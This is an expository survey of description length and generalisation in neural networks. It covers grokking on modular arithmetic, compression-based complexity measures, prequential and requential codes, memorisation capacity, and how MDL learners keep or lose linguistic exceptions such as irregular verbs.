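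The length penalty, however, contributed little to this result and could do harm. With a codebook of 36 entries, NEO's score on new combinations fell from 0.976 to 0.160 when Baek and colleagues raised λ to 1.2. NEO had begun to store pairs such as "left, then down" as single operations, which made its programs shorter but useless for other combinations. Program lengths matched the true number of moves when λ was 1.0 or 0.8. By the formula, 1.0 applies no penalty and 0.8 favours longer programs.

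The problem was the objective, which counts a program's steps but not the length of the codebook. An operation that performs two moves counts as one step, however many bits its definition would take. The full description length would include those definitions, as it did for libraries of named fragments. Without them, the shortest program for any change is a single codebook entry that stores the whole change.

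## Modular arithmetic networks that memorise before they generalise

Most neural networks train without a penalty on description length. The usual substitute is weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and acts much like an L2 penalty. Although L2 did badly on the formal languages, weight decay can turn a network that has memorised its training cases into one that follows a general rule on small tables of modular arithmetic.

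Modular arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, so 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. A researcher trains a network on a random share of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an unrelated symbol, with no indication that 20 comes after 19. Storing the answers to 30% of the sums takes about 26,000 bits, at 6.8 bits per answer, and doesn't help with the other 70%. The expression (a+b)%113 covers the whole table in nine characters, or 72 bits.

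Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers on tables of this kind. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table as the training set. The network got nearly all the training cases right within 1,000 steps. It showed little improvement on the held-out cases until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking". With more training data the delay mostly disappeared, and with less it grew quickly. On a task about combining permutations, when the training set was 25–30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the table from it lengthened the wait for generalisation by 40 to 50%.

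The networks failed to learn some short rules. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they only memorised the answers, even when trained on 95% of the table. The formula takes far fewer bits than the roughly 59,000 needed to store those answers, so either gradient descent did not find it or the network had no compact way to express it.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what one of these networks computes after it has generalised. It was a one-layer transformer, trained with weight decay on 30% of the sums modulo 113. Its method resembles adding hours on a clock face with 113 hours:

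1. Turn each of the two numbers into a rotation, so that a becomes a/113 of a full turn.
2. Combine the two rotations, using the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of angles.
3. For each possible answer c, rotate back by c and take the cosine of the resulting angle. If c is right, the rotation returns to its starting point and the cosine is 1, the highest possible value.

Adding around a circle wraps the sum automatically, because 120 steps end at the same place as 7 steps. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a straight line.

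One clock alone separates the answers poorly, since neighbouring hours have almost the same cosine. The network therefore uses five clocks, on which adding 1 moves the hand 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours. On the first, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is only one hour short of a full turn. If all five clocks are weighted equally, that answer scores 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

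Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the predictions clearly worse, while deleting everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the output outside the rule was slightly harmful. Multiplication modulo a prime reduces to addition, because every non-zero number is a power of one fixed number and multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a trained transformer uses this shortcut, adding the exponents on a circle.

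Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much the network relied on them throughout training. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised without them. From then until about pass 9,400, the rotation circuit gradually took over the training cases, while the test loss stayed high. It then fell suddenly between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the weights shrank sharply and the memorised part disappeared. The network had therefore learned the general rule before it could apply it to new sums, presumably because the memorised part was still adding wrong answers there. Discarding the stored answers did not reduce training accuracy, because every sum in the table obeys the rule.

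### The critical data size

Why would training discard a memorised solution that already gets every training case right? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, base their answer on the training objective,

cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights).

The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the cross-entropy falls as the right answer's logit rises relative to the others. Larger weights produce larger logits, but the training objective also penalises large weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm, the square root of the sum of squared weights. When two circuits both get every training case right, training can still reduce the objective by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

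Generalisation is delayed only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues illustrated this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training cases. When the general circuit needed half the norm of the other but started more slowly, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed twice the norm, it never took over. When both circuits learned equally fast, there was no delay.

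A memorising circuit has to change for nearly every case added to the training set, so the norm it needs for a given logit should grow with the data. The rotation circuit already handles the new case and needs no extra norm. At some critical data size, the two circuits need the same norm for a given logit. The network should memorise below that size and generalise above it.

This is the same comparison as between Alice's list of labels and her 60-bit rule, with weight norm in place of bits. Both circuits fit the training data, so L(D|H) is nearly the same for both and only their weight norms matter. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical dataset size would not depend on the strength of the weight decay, since stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits.

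The first experiments measured separately the weight norm needed to memorise and to generalise. Networks trained on random labels can only memorise, and as the training set grew, they needed a larger norm to produce the same logit. For networks that relied almost entirely on rotation, the general solution, the required norm did not change with the amount of data. However, the required norm also depended heavily on the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less norm than some of the general ones.

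The more surprising prediction was that a network could lose a rule it had already learned. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training on a small subset. The rule still gave the right answer for every sum in the subset, but when the subset was small enough, test accuracy dropped from 100% to almost zero. The drop occurred at nearly the same subset size for every strength of weight decay. They called this loss of accuracy "ungrokking" and also found it on other modular and permutation tasks.

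Near the critical dataset size, training should not clearly favour either circuit. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling test accuracy, including one that reached 83%. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it, since training could also have settled on one circuit or the other.

The critical size depends on the network's starting point, however. Retrained networks had a test accuracy of about 70% with 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network trained from scratch needed about 2,000 to reach the same level. Varma and colleagues call the concept oversimplified because the starting point affects which circuits training finds. If norm corresponded to bits, a threshold of 1,000 sums would make the rotation circuit as long as 1,000 stored answers, or about 6,800 bits, while the rule takes 72 bits as typed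 text.

### Compressing the network during training

Weight norm is only a stand-in for description length, as the weight that stored sixteen leap-year labels showed. Several groups have tried to measure a network's complexity more directly during training. Running an ordinary compression program on the weights reveals little, because random digits left over from initialisation take up most of the compressed file.

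In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) removed noise from a network's weights before compressing them. They dropped the weakest components of each weight matrix, rounded the remaining numbers to a coarse grid, and compressed the result with bzip2. They searched automatically for the settings that gave the smallest file, accepting only simplified networks whose training loss stayed within a set distance of the original's. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than with naive compression.

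DeMoss and colleagues applied this to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The compressed size of regularised networks rose during memorisation and fell as test accuracy improved. Unregularised networks never generalised, and their compressed size rose and stayed high. DeMoss and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on complexity, which added noise to the weights, as in Hinton and van Camp's scheme, and favoured matrices with few strong components. Combined with weight decay, this penalty produced the smallest compressed networks.

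The main measurement allowed the training loss to change by up to 1, which is about 1.4 bits per answer if the loss uses natural logarithms. That is large compared with the 6.8 bits needed for a whole answer, but the rise and fall also appeared with other tolerances. The compression method mattered more. When DeMoss and colleagues rounded the weights without simplifying the matrices, they no longer saw the fall in networks trained with weight decay on addition and subtraction. A flat curve may therefore mean only that the compression method failed to capture the pattern.

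The bounds were also too loose to guarantee anything about test error, so the networks' measured length does not explain why they predicted well. DeMoss and colleagues used a formula similar to Grünwald and Langford's criterion, with a square root of length over sample size. With 20% of the table used for training, a network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte for this formula to give an error bound below 100%.

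Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, measured the complexity of the function a network computes rather than the size of the file that stores it. Many networks behave like a patchwork of linear functions, and a simpler network uses fewer patches. They estimated the number of patches by moving in a straight line from one input to another and checking whether the output also changed in a straight line. If it did, the two inputs probably shared a patch. They repeated this for all pairs and grouped the inputs to get an effective number of patches, which they called the linear mapping number.

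On addition modulo 31 and on a permutation task, this number fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation, roughly in line with the test loss. On a third task, which compares two five-digit binary numbers digit by digit, it rose again briefly after the network had generalised, with turning points at about 15 and 20. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network switched between treating the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) alike, which takes three mappings per digit, and treating them separately, which takes four. If so, complexity can rise without loss of generalisation. The steady fall on modular addition appeared in only one of the network's layers.

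A third measure detects repetition among the weights. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97 and sorted the weights of each layer into four equal-sized groups by value. They cut the resulting grids into 4 × 4 blocks and gave each block a low score if short random programs often print it. Repeated blocks added little to the total. The total stayed high during memorisation and dropped sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, as the network began to generalise. Weight decay could not have caused this drop simply by shrinking all the weights, because the sorting ignores their overall scale. However, unlike DeMoss and colleagues' measure, the score does not include a check that the sorted weights still compute the right answers.

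Zhang and colleagues also built a simplified model in which the link between compression and generalisation can be calculated. It has one weight for every pair of frequencies, 9,409 in all, and minimises its prediction error plus a penalty for each non-zero weight. The penalty grows slowly with the amount of data. The model first memorises with a dense grid of weights and later keeps only about 97, one for each matching pair of frequencies. But this sharp transition comes from the penalty Zhang and colleagues added, which ordinary training lacks. They call the parallel with real transformers a hypothesis, "not a proof about SGD" (stochastic gradient descent).

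### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

In all these measurements, complexity falls at about the time the network generalises. Pressure towards simplicity could be driving the change, or any network that finds the rule could end up simpler. Varma and colleagues' retraining experiments support a causal role for weight norm, because they changed only the amount of data and the networks switched from the rule to memorisation, as predicted. But their explanation depends on weight decay, and Power and colleagues' million-step run used none. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their account. They suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, though less strongly, which would add to the effect of weight decay.

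*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why networks without weight decay often fail to generalise. After a network gets every training case right, it can keep reducing its loss by scaling up all its logits, which makes it more confident without changing its answers. But computers store these numbers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, adding anything smaller than 2^−23 to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the right answer's logit leads the others by about 16, the wrong answers' terms are therefore too small to affect the calculation, and the loss is rounded to zero. The right answer then no longer provides any gradient, and learning stalls.

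Prieto and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax, which converts logits to probabilities, with a function that grows much more slowly. Networks trained with the softmax on 40% of the sums modulo 113 had stayed at chance on the test set without weight decay. With the new function they generalised after a delay, still without weight decay, and their weight norm rose substantially, so grokking does not require a shrinking norm.

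They could also remove the delay. Networks generalised quickly when trained with an optimiser that discarded the part of each update that only scaled up the logits. In another experiment, they encoded each number as a random string of 14 binary digits instead of giving it its own input. This made memorising harder, and training and test accuracy rose together without any regularisation. The rule and the table of sums were unchanged, so the length of the delay depends partly on the optimiser and on how the inputs are encoded.

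These results also weaken the comparison with unregularised networks. Nanda and colleagues and DeMoss and colleagues both found that networks did not generalise without regularisation, and DeMoss and colleagues found that the compressed size of their unregularised networks never fell. If rounding errors stopped those networks from learning, their complexity would have stayed high whether or not simplicity normally drives generalisation.

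Other work also separates grokking from weight decay. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a model that can generalise late without any weight decay, but regularisation determines whether it can reach a given test error at all. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) traced the delay to a mismatch in how training and test loss depend on weight norm. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found grokking even in linear regression and Gaussian processes, and suggested that it may occur wherever both error and complexity guide the search for a solution.

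A network's description length can fall even as the norm of its weights rises. Doubling every weight, for example, doubles the norm but adds almost no information. Applying DeMoss and colleagues' compression method to the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained without regularisation would test whether description length falls in those networks too. If it did, ordinary gradient descent would be finding shorter descriptions without an explicit penalty on the size of the weights. This result would not show whether the shorter description caused the better predictions, because a network that has learned the rule can predict correctly without its stored answers and could lose them afterwards.

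## How much information a large trained network stores

Researchers have tried to measure how much information the weights of a large trained network contain, and whether that is enough to hold the training cases. They can't check whether such a network has found the right rule, as they can with modular addition, because nobody knows a comparable rule for recognising photographs or continuing a text.

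### Real labels and random labels

The number of weights alone does not determine how much information a trained network stores, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random. The architecture and optimiser settings were the same both times. An Inception network with 1.65 million weights got every training image right in both cases. After training on the true labels without regularisation, it classified 86% of new images correctly. After training on random labels, it got 10% right, which is chance. Training on random labels took at most a few times longer.

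Random labels follow no rule, so the second network must have memorised them. With ten equally likely classes, each label takes 3.3 bits to store, and all of them together take 166,000 bits. The network's weights, at 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits, over 300 times as many. The first network also had ample room for a lookup table, so we can't tell from its perfect training score whether it built one.

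Weight decay determined whether many of the modular arithmetic networks generalised, but it mattered little for Inception. Removing it changed Inception's test accuracy by less than one percentage point, and Inception could still fit random labels when trained with weight decay. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that such a learner generalises well without having a simple model class. If simplicity explains the good predictions, it must be the simplicity of the particular function that training finds.

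Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. Each network had learned the remaining regularity and stored the wrong labels as exceptions to it.

### Several lengths for one network

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compares codes for sending the CIFAR-10 labels to someone who already has the images. The networks differ from row to row because each code works best with a different kind of network.

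| Code | Bits | Share of the plain code | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels sent directly | 166,000 | 1 | 10% |
| Every weight at 32 bits | over 428 million | over 2,500 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 14 million | over 83 | 93.3% |
| Noisy weights, with bits back | 89,000 | 0.54 | under 70% |
| Prequential code | 45,300 | 0.27 | 93.3% |

A file of weights records every digit, including digits that make no difference to the predictions, and it grows with the network whether or not the network has learned anything. Rounding each weight from 32 bits to four makes the file eight times smaller, but doubling the number of weights still doubles its size. The prequential code never sends the weights, and it uses many bits only for labels that the network predicts badly.

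These lengths are consistent because each is only an upper bound on the shortest description. A network whose weights fill hundreds of millions of bits can be described in 45,300 bits or less when Alice and Bob already share the images and training set-up.

The prequential code also separates the two networks in the random-label experiment. Blier and Ollivier point out that a network that has memorised random labels does not shorten the message, because those labels are as hard to compress as coin tosses. Alice still has to send at least about 166,000 bits, whereas a good network for the true labels reduces the message to 45,300 bits.

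Part of those 45,300 bits reflects slow learning at the start. The best network began to save bits on new labels after about 1,000 images, but its total code length fell below the plain code's only after 5,000. The 45,300 bits also exclude anything a network learns about the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images with true labels. The first stage sometimes helped the second and sometimes hurt it, so the weights had stored something besides the random labels.

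### Requential coding

The prequential code works less well for language models, where Alice has to send the text itself. Even a perfect model could not predict every word, so she has to send the unpredictable part in full. A common remedy is to subtract the number of bits the final model would need for the same text. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes the result as the area under the learning curve above the final loss. However, the difference between two message lengths is not a message from which Bob could rebuild the model. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate and acknowledges that it is not rigorous.

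Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, give a code that does let Bob rebuild a model. It involves two networks. Alice wants to send the "student", while the "teacher" trains on real text and stays with her. She and Bob share the student's starting weights, its training procedure and a random seed. Each round has four steps:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text from the seed. Bob can generate the same series.
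2. Alice uses the teacher's probabilities to accept one candidate, by a rule that makes the accepted batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. She sends Bob the number of that candidate.
4. Both train their copies of the student on the accepted batch.

A coin can illustrate the saving. Suppose the student gives heads and tails equal probability, while the teacher gives heads a probability of 75%. Alice goes through the student's tosses in order, accepting every head and one tail in three. Three quarters of the tosses she accepts are heads, as the teacher requires. Sending a particular toss in the student's code would take 1 bit. Alice only needs Bob to have some toss with the right odds, and for this the minimum is the KL divergence between the two distributions:

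0.75 log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.19 bits.

The average message comes close to this minimum when the acceptance rule is more efficient and the candidates are large batches. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the divergence for a whole batch is K bits, the expected message is at most K + 2 log₂(1 + K) + 5.21 bits long. Their batches contain over 100,000 tokens (words, parts of words, characters or pixels, depending on the data), so the extra terms hardly matter. The student's description length is then roughly the sum of the divergences over all rounds. If the student's predictions already match the teacher's, a batch takes only a few bits to send, however unpredictable its contents are.

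To send the messages, Alice would have to examine about 2^K candidates per batch, which is infeasible even when the divergence K is only a few hundred bits. Qiu and colleagues therefore never send them. They draw the batches directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. This proves that a short code exists, although nobody could use it at full efficiency.

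The comparison used models with 100 million weights, trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or images. The requential code was ten to a hundred times shorter per token than the prequential code, which was longer than the file of 32-bit weights and so did not compress the model. For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, which is close to the best ratio for a fixed computing budget, the requential code took about 1 bit per weight.

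That figure describes the student, which only approximates the teacher. A model trained in the ordinary way corresponds to the teacher. To keep the code short, Qiu and colleagues also averaged the teacher's recent weights and periodically reset the teacher to the student's state, then retrained it on real data until it returned to its earlier loss. This keeps the teacher closer to the student than an ordinary model would be.

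### From a short code to a guarantee

A code for a network gives a bound on its error for new data, much as program length did in the Occam bound. For independent cases and a loss between 0 and 1, the version that Qiu and colleagues quote is

expected loss ≤ training loss + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where L is the length of the code in bits, n the number of cases and δ the permitted chance of failure. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family. These bounds also cover a learner that returns a distribution over networks instead of a single one. In that case the KL divergence from a prior, fixed in advance, replaces the code length, and this is the length that the bits-back argument gives for noisy weights.

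Successive tokens of text are not independent, so Qiu and colleagues use a related bound in which the number of bits per training token replaces L/n. At 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, its two main terms come to about 0.9 bits per token for a code of 1 bit per weight, and 2.9 for a code of 4 bits per weight. A third term depends on how much the loss varies between tokens.

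The previous best bounds on the loss of such models relied on rounding weights to 4 bits. Qiu and colleagues obtained tighter bounds, even when they assumed that rounding did not harm the older method's predictions. With 2 billion characters of web text, the guaranteed loss fell from 2.2 to 2.0 bits per character as the model grew from 1.7 million to 247 million weights. With codes that list the weights, the guaranteed loss rose as the model grew, because the codes became longer.

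When data and model size grew together, the number of bits per weight fell along a power law, excluding the smallest models. If this continued indefinitely, the guaranteed upper limit on the gap between training and test loss would shrink to zero. The evidence for the trend comes from models of up to about a billion weights. Like the Occam bound, the guarantee holds only for text from the same source as the training data.

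### Larger models with shorter codes

Qiu and colleagues also compared how many bits models of different sizes needed to reach the smallest model's final loss. Larger models needed fewer bits, across a hundredfold range of sizes. A larger model learns more from each batch, so Alice has to send fewer corrections before it reaches that loss. An ensemble of eight networks, whose predictions are averaged, also needed fewer bits than a single network to reach the single network's loss, because one stream of messages trained all eight.

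This comparison favours larger models in that the code length ignores the extra computation Bob needs to decode them. Qiu and colleagues suggest that smaller models might also compress further if Alice and Bob used a larger model to encode their training data. The result therefore shows that more weights need not mean a longer description, but it doesn't establish that small models are more complex, since shorter codes for them may exist.

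Training repeatedly on the same data has the opposite effect. In a run with 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling over several passes, but the code grew faster than the loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass. The calculation correctly predicts that the gap between training and test loss will widen as the model memorises. However, the requential code can only grow, so if a network stored its training cases and later discarded them, as the modular arithmetic networks did, the code would still include the bits used to store them.

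The measure also distinguishes data that contain a lot of information from data that contain a lot a model can learn. Qiu and colleagues trained models for one pass over 5 billion tokens of several kinds of data. By this measure, random strings and trivially repetitive strings both had very short codes, images had longer ones, and text had the longest. The prequential code had similar lengths for random strings, images and text because it included all their unpredictable content.

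### Prequential regret

For image classifiers, Yang and colleagues use the simpler subtraction, which gives their prequential regret. They prove that, under one condition, the expected regret is at least as large as a particular description length of the trained weights. This description uses a code that gives short codewords to weights that training often produces from the same images when the labels vary. Nobody could write this code down, but the theorem puts an upper limit on its average codeword length.

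The condition holds if the trained network assigns its training labels at least as high a probability as would someone who knew the images, the final weights and how the training procedure behaves. It fails if the network fits its labels badly. It can also fail in the case of most interest here, when the network memorises so strongly that the labels can be almost uniquely determined from its weights. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly for real networks.

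Without the condition, the full prequential length is still a valid, though weaker, upper bound on the information the weights contain about the labels. The weights cannot contain more information about the labels than the labels themselves do, and no code for the labels can be shorter on average than the information in them. The condition is needed only to justify subtracting the final training loss, which is small for a network that fits its labels well.

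Yang and colleagues then derive a bound on test errors, but it guarantees nothing for a network that makes no training errors. Their description has to state which of the m + n available cases formed the training set. If the network gets all m training cases right and all n test cases wrong, the probability that a random split would separate the cases this way is 1/C(m + n, n). The bound rules out only less likely events, so it allows a network to be wrong about every test case, however small the regret.

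Yang and colleagues trained 540 networks on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes and amounts of weight decay, each on 15,000 images. Across the networks that fitted at least 85% of their labels, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the generalisation gap, the difference between training and test performance. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in accuracy. The rank correlations for the regret were lower than its Pearson correlation, at 0.88 (Spearman) and 0.68 (Kendall). On CIFAR-100, the Pearson correlation was also above 0.9 across 99 networks. Three of those networks had a negative regret, which cannot be a description length. All three had fitted less than a quarter of their training labels.

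A high correlation between the regret and the generalisation gap is partly built into the way the regret is measured. The prequential code tests each network on labels it has not yet seen, and half of these tests come after it has trained on roughly half the data. The regret is therefore close to an average test loss minus the training loss, while the generalisation gap in loss is the final test loss minus the training loss. The regret is useful because it needs no separate test set, but its correlation with the gap is weak evidence that short descriptions cause good predictions, since both measure performance on unseen cases.

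Regret also counts memorised labels as part of the model. For a network that has fitted 50,000 random labels, regret is at least about 166,000 bits. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a measure that subtracts the loss on new cases instead of the training loss. A network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new cases, so this measure does not count the stored labels as something the network has learned.

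### How much a language model can memorise

All these codes give upper limits on the information in a trained network. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, instead measured how much a model can be made to store. They trained models on strings of random tokens, whose information content they knew exactly, then measured how many bits the strings took to encode using the trained model. The reduction in bits must be memorised information, because random strings contain no rule to learn.

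As the data set grew, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at an average of 3.5 bits per weight for models with 16-bit weights and 3.8 for those with 32-bit weights. Doubling the precision added only about 9% to the capacity, so training could not use most of the digits in a weight file to store information.

Capacity varies between networks. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the same approach with random labels and obtained about 0.8 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per weight for invented facts. Measured capacity also depends on training time. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested small sets of extra weights attached to existing language models. One set stored at least 2 bits per weight. Others measured zero on the largest data sets, because 16,000 training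 steps were too few to bring the code length of any random sequence below the 704 bits needed to write it out directly.

Measuring how much real text a model has memorised requires separating memorised information from general knowledge. A model might complete "2^100 =" because it saw the answer in training or because it can do the arithmetic. Morris and colleagues compare the model with a larger reference model trained on much more text of the same kind. If the reference model predicts a passage equally well, they count the prediction as general. They count only the bits that the smaller model saves beyond what the reference model saves as "unintended memorisation". However, the reference model has also trained on these passages, so it may have memorised some of them itself, and the method would then count those as general knowledge.

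By this measure, models memorised real text until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text than that, they stored less about individual passages and more of what the passages had in common. Morris and colleagues call this turning point "grokking", although it depends on the amount of data rather than the length of training.

The largest current training sets are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it cannot have memorised more than a tiny share of its text word for word. It could still have memorised particular passages, especially ones that occur many times. The requential code of about 1 bit per weight suggests that ordinary language models hold much less information than their capacity allows.

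### Whether training favours simple functions

Qiu and colleagues compressed models trained without weight decay or any penalty on description length. Such a network can have a short description even if training did not select for one, because any learner that predicts well after seeing few cases will have a short prequential code, whatever made it learn quickly.

One proposed explanation is that most settings of a network's weights compute simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue for this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). They define a function's prior probability as the chance that random weights compute it. For small Boolean functions, which map yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no output, this prior strongly favours functions with short descriptions. Combined with the training data, it also predicts quite accurately which functions gradient descent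 finds. On this account, gradient descent finds simple functions more often because more weight settings compute them, so it need not compare descriptions.

The bias toward simple functions has to be strong, because complex functions far outnumber them. A function of seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 yes-or-no outputs, so there are 2^128 such functions. If a learner sees 64 of the outputs, 2^64 functions still fit, and nearly all of them are useless for predicting the other 64. With equal priors, a simple function among them would have a probability of only 2^−64. Suppose instead that a function with a K-bit description has a prior of about 2^−K. A 20-bit function that fits has a prior of 2^−20, while the 2^64 arbitrary ones, at 2^−128 each, total only 2^−64. The simple function is about 2^44 times as probable as all the arbitrary ones together.

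Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory extends this idea to continuous weights. In classical statistics, describing a model's d adjustable numbers takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits after n cases, which would be 13 million bits for Inception on CIFAR-10. Blier and Ollivier point out that the formula assumes, among other things, that different weights give different predictions, which is false for neural networks. Watanabe's theory replaces d/2 with a "learning coefficient", which measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the allowed loss falls. If many changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, the coefficient is far below d/2, and fewer digits are needed to describe a good network. Work combining this theory with MDL uses the coefficient to measure a network's description length. However, the theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to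 every setting of the weights, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them.

The random-label experiments are consistent with a built-in preference for simplicity. No simple function fits random labels, so a learner that prefers simple functions but must fit its data will end up with a complex one. The experiments do show that any such preference is too weak to stop a network from learning random labels.

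The functions that are simple for a network to learn need not be those with short programs. Gradient descent missed the short solution to parity, and it found no general rule for some modular polynomials. A preference for simplicity can also do harm. Harshay Shah and colleagues reported in 2020 that networks may rely entirely on the simplest useful feature of their inputs and ignore more complex features that predict better.

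Blier and Ollivier found that penalising description length can prevent memorisation that ordinary training allows. They gave random labels to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units. With ordinary training, the network memorised the labels. When it was trained to minimise the bits-back description length instead, the information in its weights fell to zero and it gave every class the same probability. With the true labels and the same objective, the weights kept some information, which made up about half of the total length. But the same kind of objective produced the CIFAR-10 network with under 70% accuracy, while ordinary training reached 93% and gave a prequential code half as long.

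## Irregular verbs and rare examples that are worth memorising

A network that dropped everything specific to single cases would lose the mistaken labels it had memorised, but it would also lose true exceptions, such as the many irregular verbs in English. Most English verbs form the past tense with -ed, but the past tense of "go" is "went", which no general rule predicts. Every speaker memorises it, and it occurs so often that storing it once greatly shortens any description of English.

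Suppose Alice sends Bob the 100,000 past-tense forms in a long text. Bob already knows which verb each form belongs to, and 1,000 of the forms are "went". If the grammar contains only the -ed rule, Alice has to mark the 1,000 places where it fails and spell four letters at each, at 4.7 bits per letter, which takes about 26,900 bits in total. If she adds "went" to the grammar instead, she names one verb out of, say, 1,000 and spells its past tense once, which takes 28.8 bits.

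Even an irregular form that occurs only once is worth adding in this code, because naming its verb takes 10 bits and marking its place in the text would take 16.6. The number of bits therefore doesn't explain why rare irregular verbs tend to become regular. A simpler reason is that some learners never hear them. If a form makes up one in 100,000 past tenses, a child who hears 100,000 of them has a 37% chance of missing it. That child will apply the rule and pass on the regular form. If each generation learns only from the one before, the irregular form has about a 1% chance of surviving ten generations. *Evolution of grammatical forms* (Luck and Mehta, 2023) gives the example of the past participle "wed", which "wedded" is slowly replacing.

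### Exceptions over a thousand generations

Roberts, Onnis and Chater simulated this kind of transmission in *Acquisition and Evolution of quasi-regular languages*, using learners that choose the grammar with the shortest total description. They studied exceptions that are harder to learn than "went". English allows "John gave the library a book" but, for many speakers, not "John donated the library a book". A child who hears "went" has evidence against "goed", but no sentence the child hears shows that the "donated" version is wrong, and its absence might only mean that it is rare. Linguists call this problem Baker's paradox.

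A learner can use description length to decide whether a sentence it has never heard is forbidden. If a sentence has probability p under the current grammar, listing it as forbidden takes log₂(1/p) bits. The remaining sentences then become more probable, which saves log₂(1/(1 − p)) bits on each sentence the learner hears. For p = 0.1, the entry takes 3.3 bits and saves 0.15 bits per sentence, so it reduces the total length after 22 sentences without the forbidden one. Roberts and colleagues used a rougher formula that gives 33. If the forbidden sentence does turn up, the grammar that forbids it needs extra bits, and other grammars then give a shorter description.

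The toy language had eight words in two categories and allowed 32 two-word sentences, with a few words much more common than the rest. The first learner heard a completely regular language. Over 1,000 generations, each new learner heard sentences produced by the previous one. When learners heard about 30 sentences each, exceptions appeared often but vanished within a few generations. With about 60 sentences, no exceptions appeared for almost 400 generations, then a set of exceptions appeared and lasted for the final 600.

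Every exception in these simulations began as a mistake, when a learner happened not to hear a permitted sentence and concluded that it was forbidden. The next learner learned only from this one and never heard the sentence, so the exception was a true fact about the language it was learning. The simulations show that a preference for short grammars need not remove exceptions. They are weaker evidence about how real exceptions arise, because the learners received the word categories and rules in advance and the sentences had no meaning.

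### The Tolerance Principle

Under the Tolerance Principle, which the linguist Charles Yang proposed in 2016, learners extend a rule to new words only if at most N/ln N of the N words in its scope are exceptions. The limit is about 22 for 100 words and 145 for 1,000. Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) explain in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* that the principle minimises processing time, whereas MDL minimises storage. A speaker who needs a past tense checks the memorised exceptions first, so producing a regular verb means going through the whole list before applying the rule. With too many exceptions, it is faster to drop the rule and search a single list of all the words, with the most common first. If a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (Zipf's law), this search takes N/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) steps on average, which is 19.3 steps for 100 words. N/ln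 N approximates this average.

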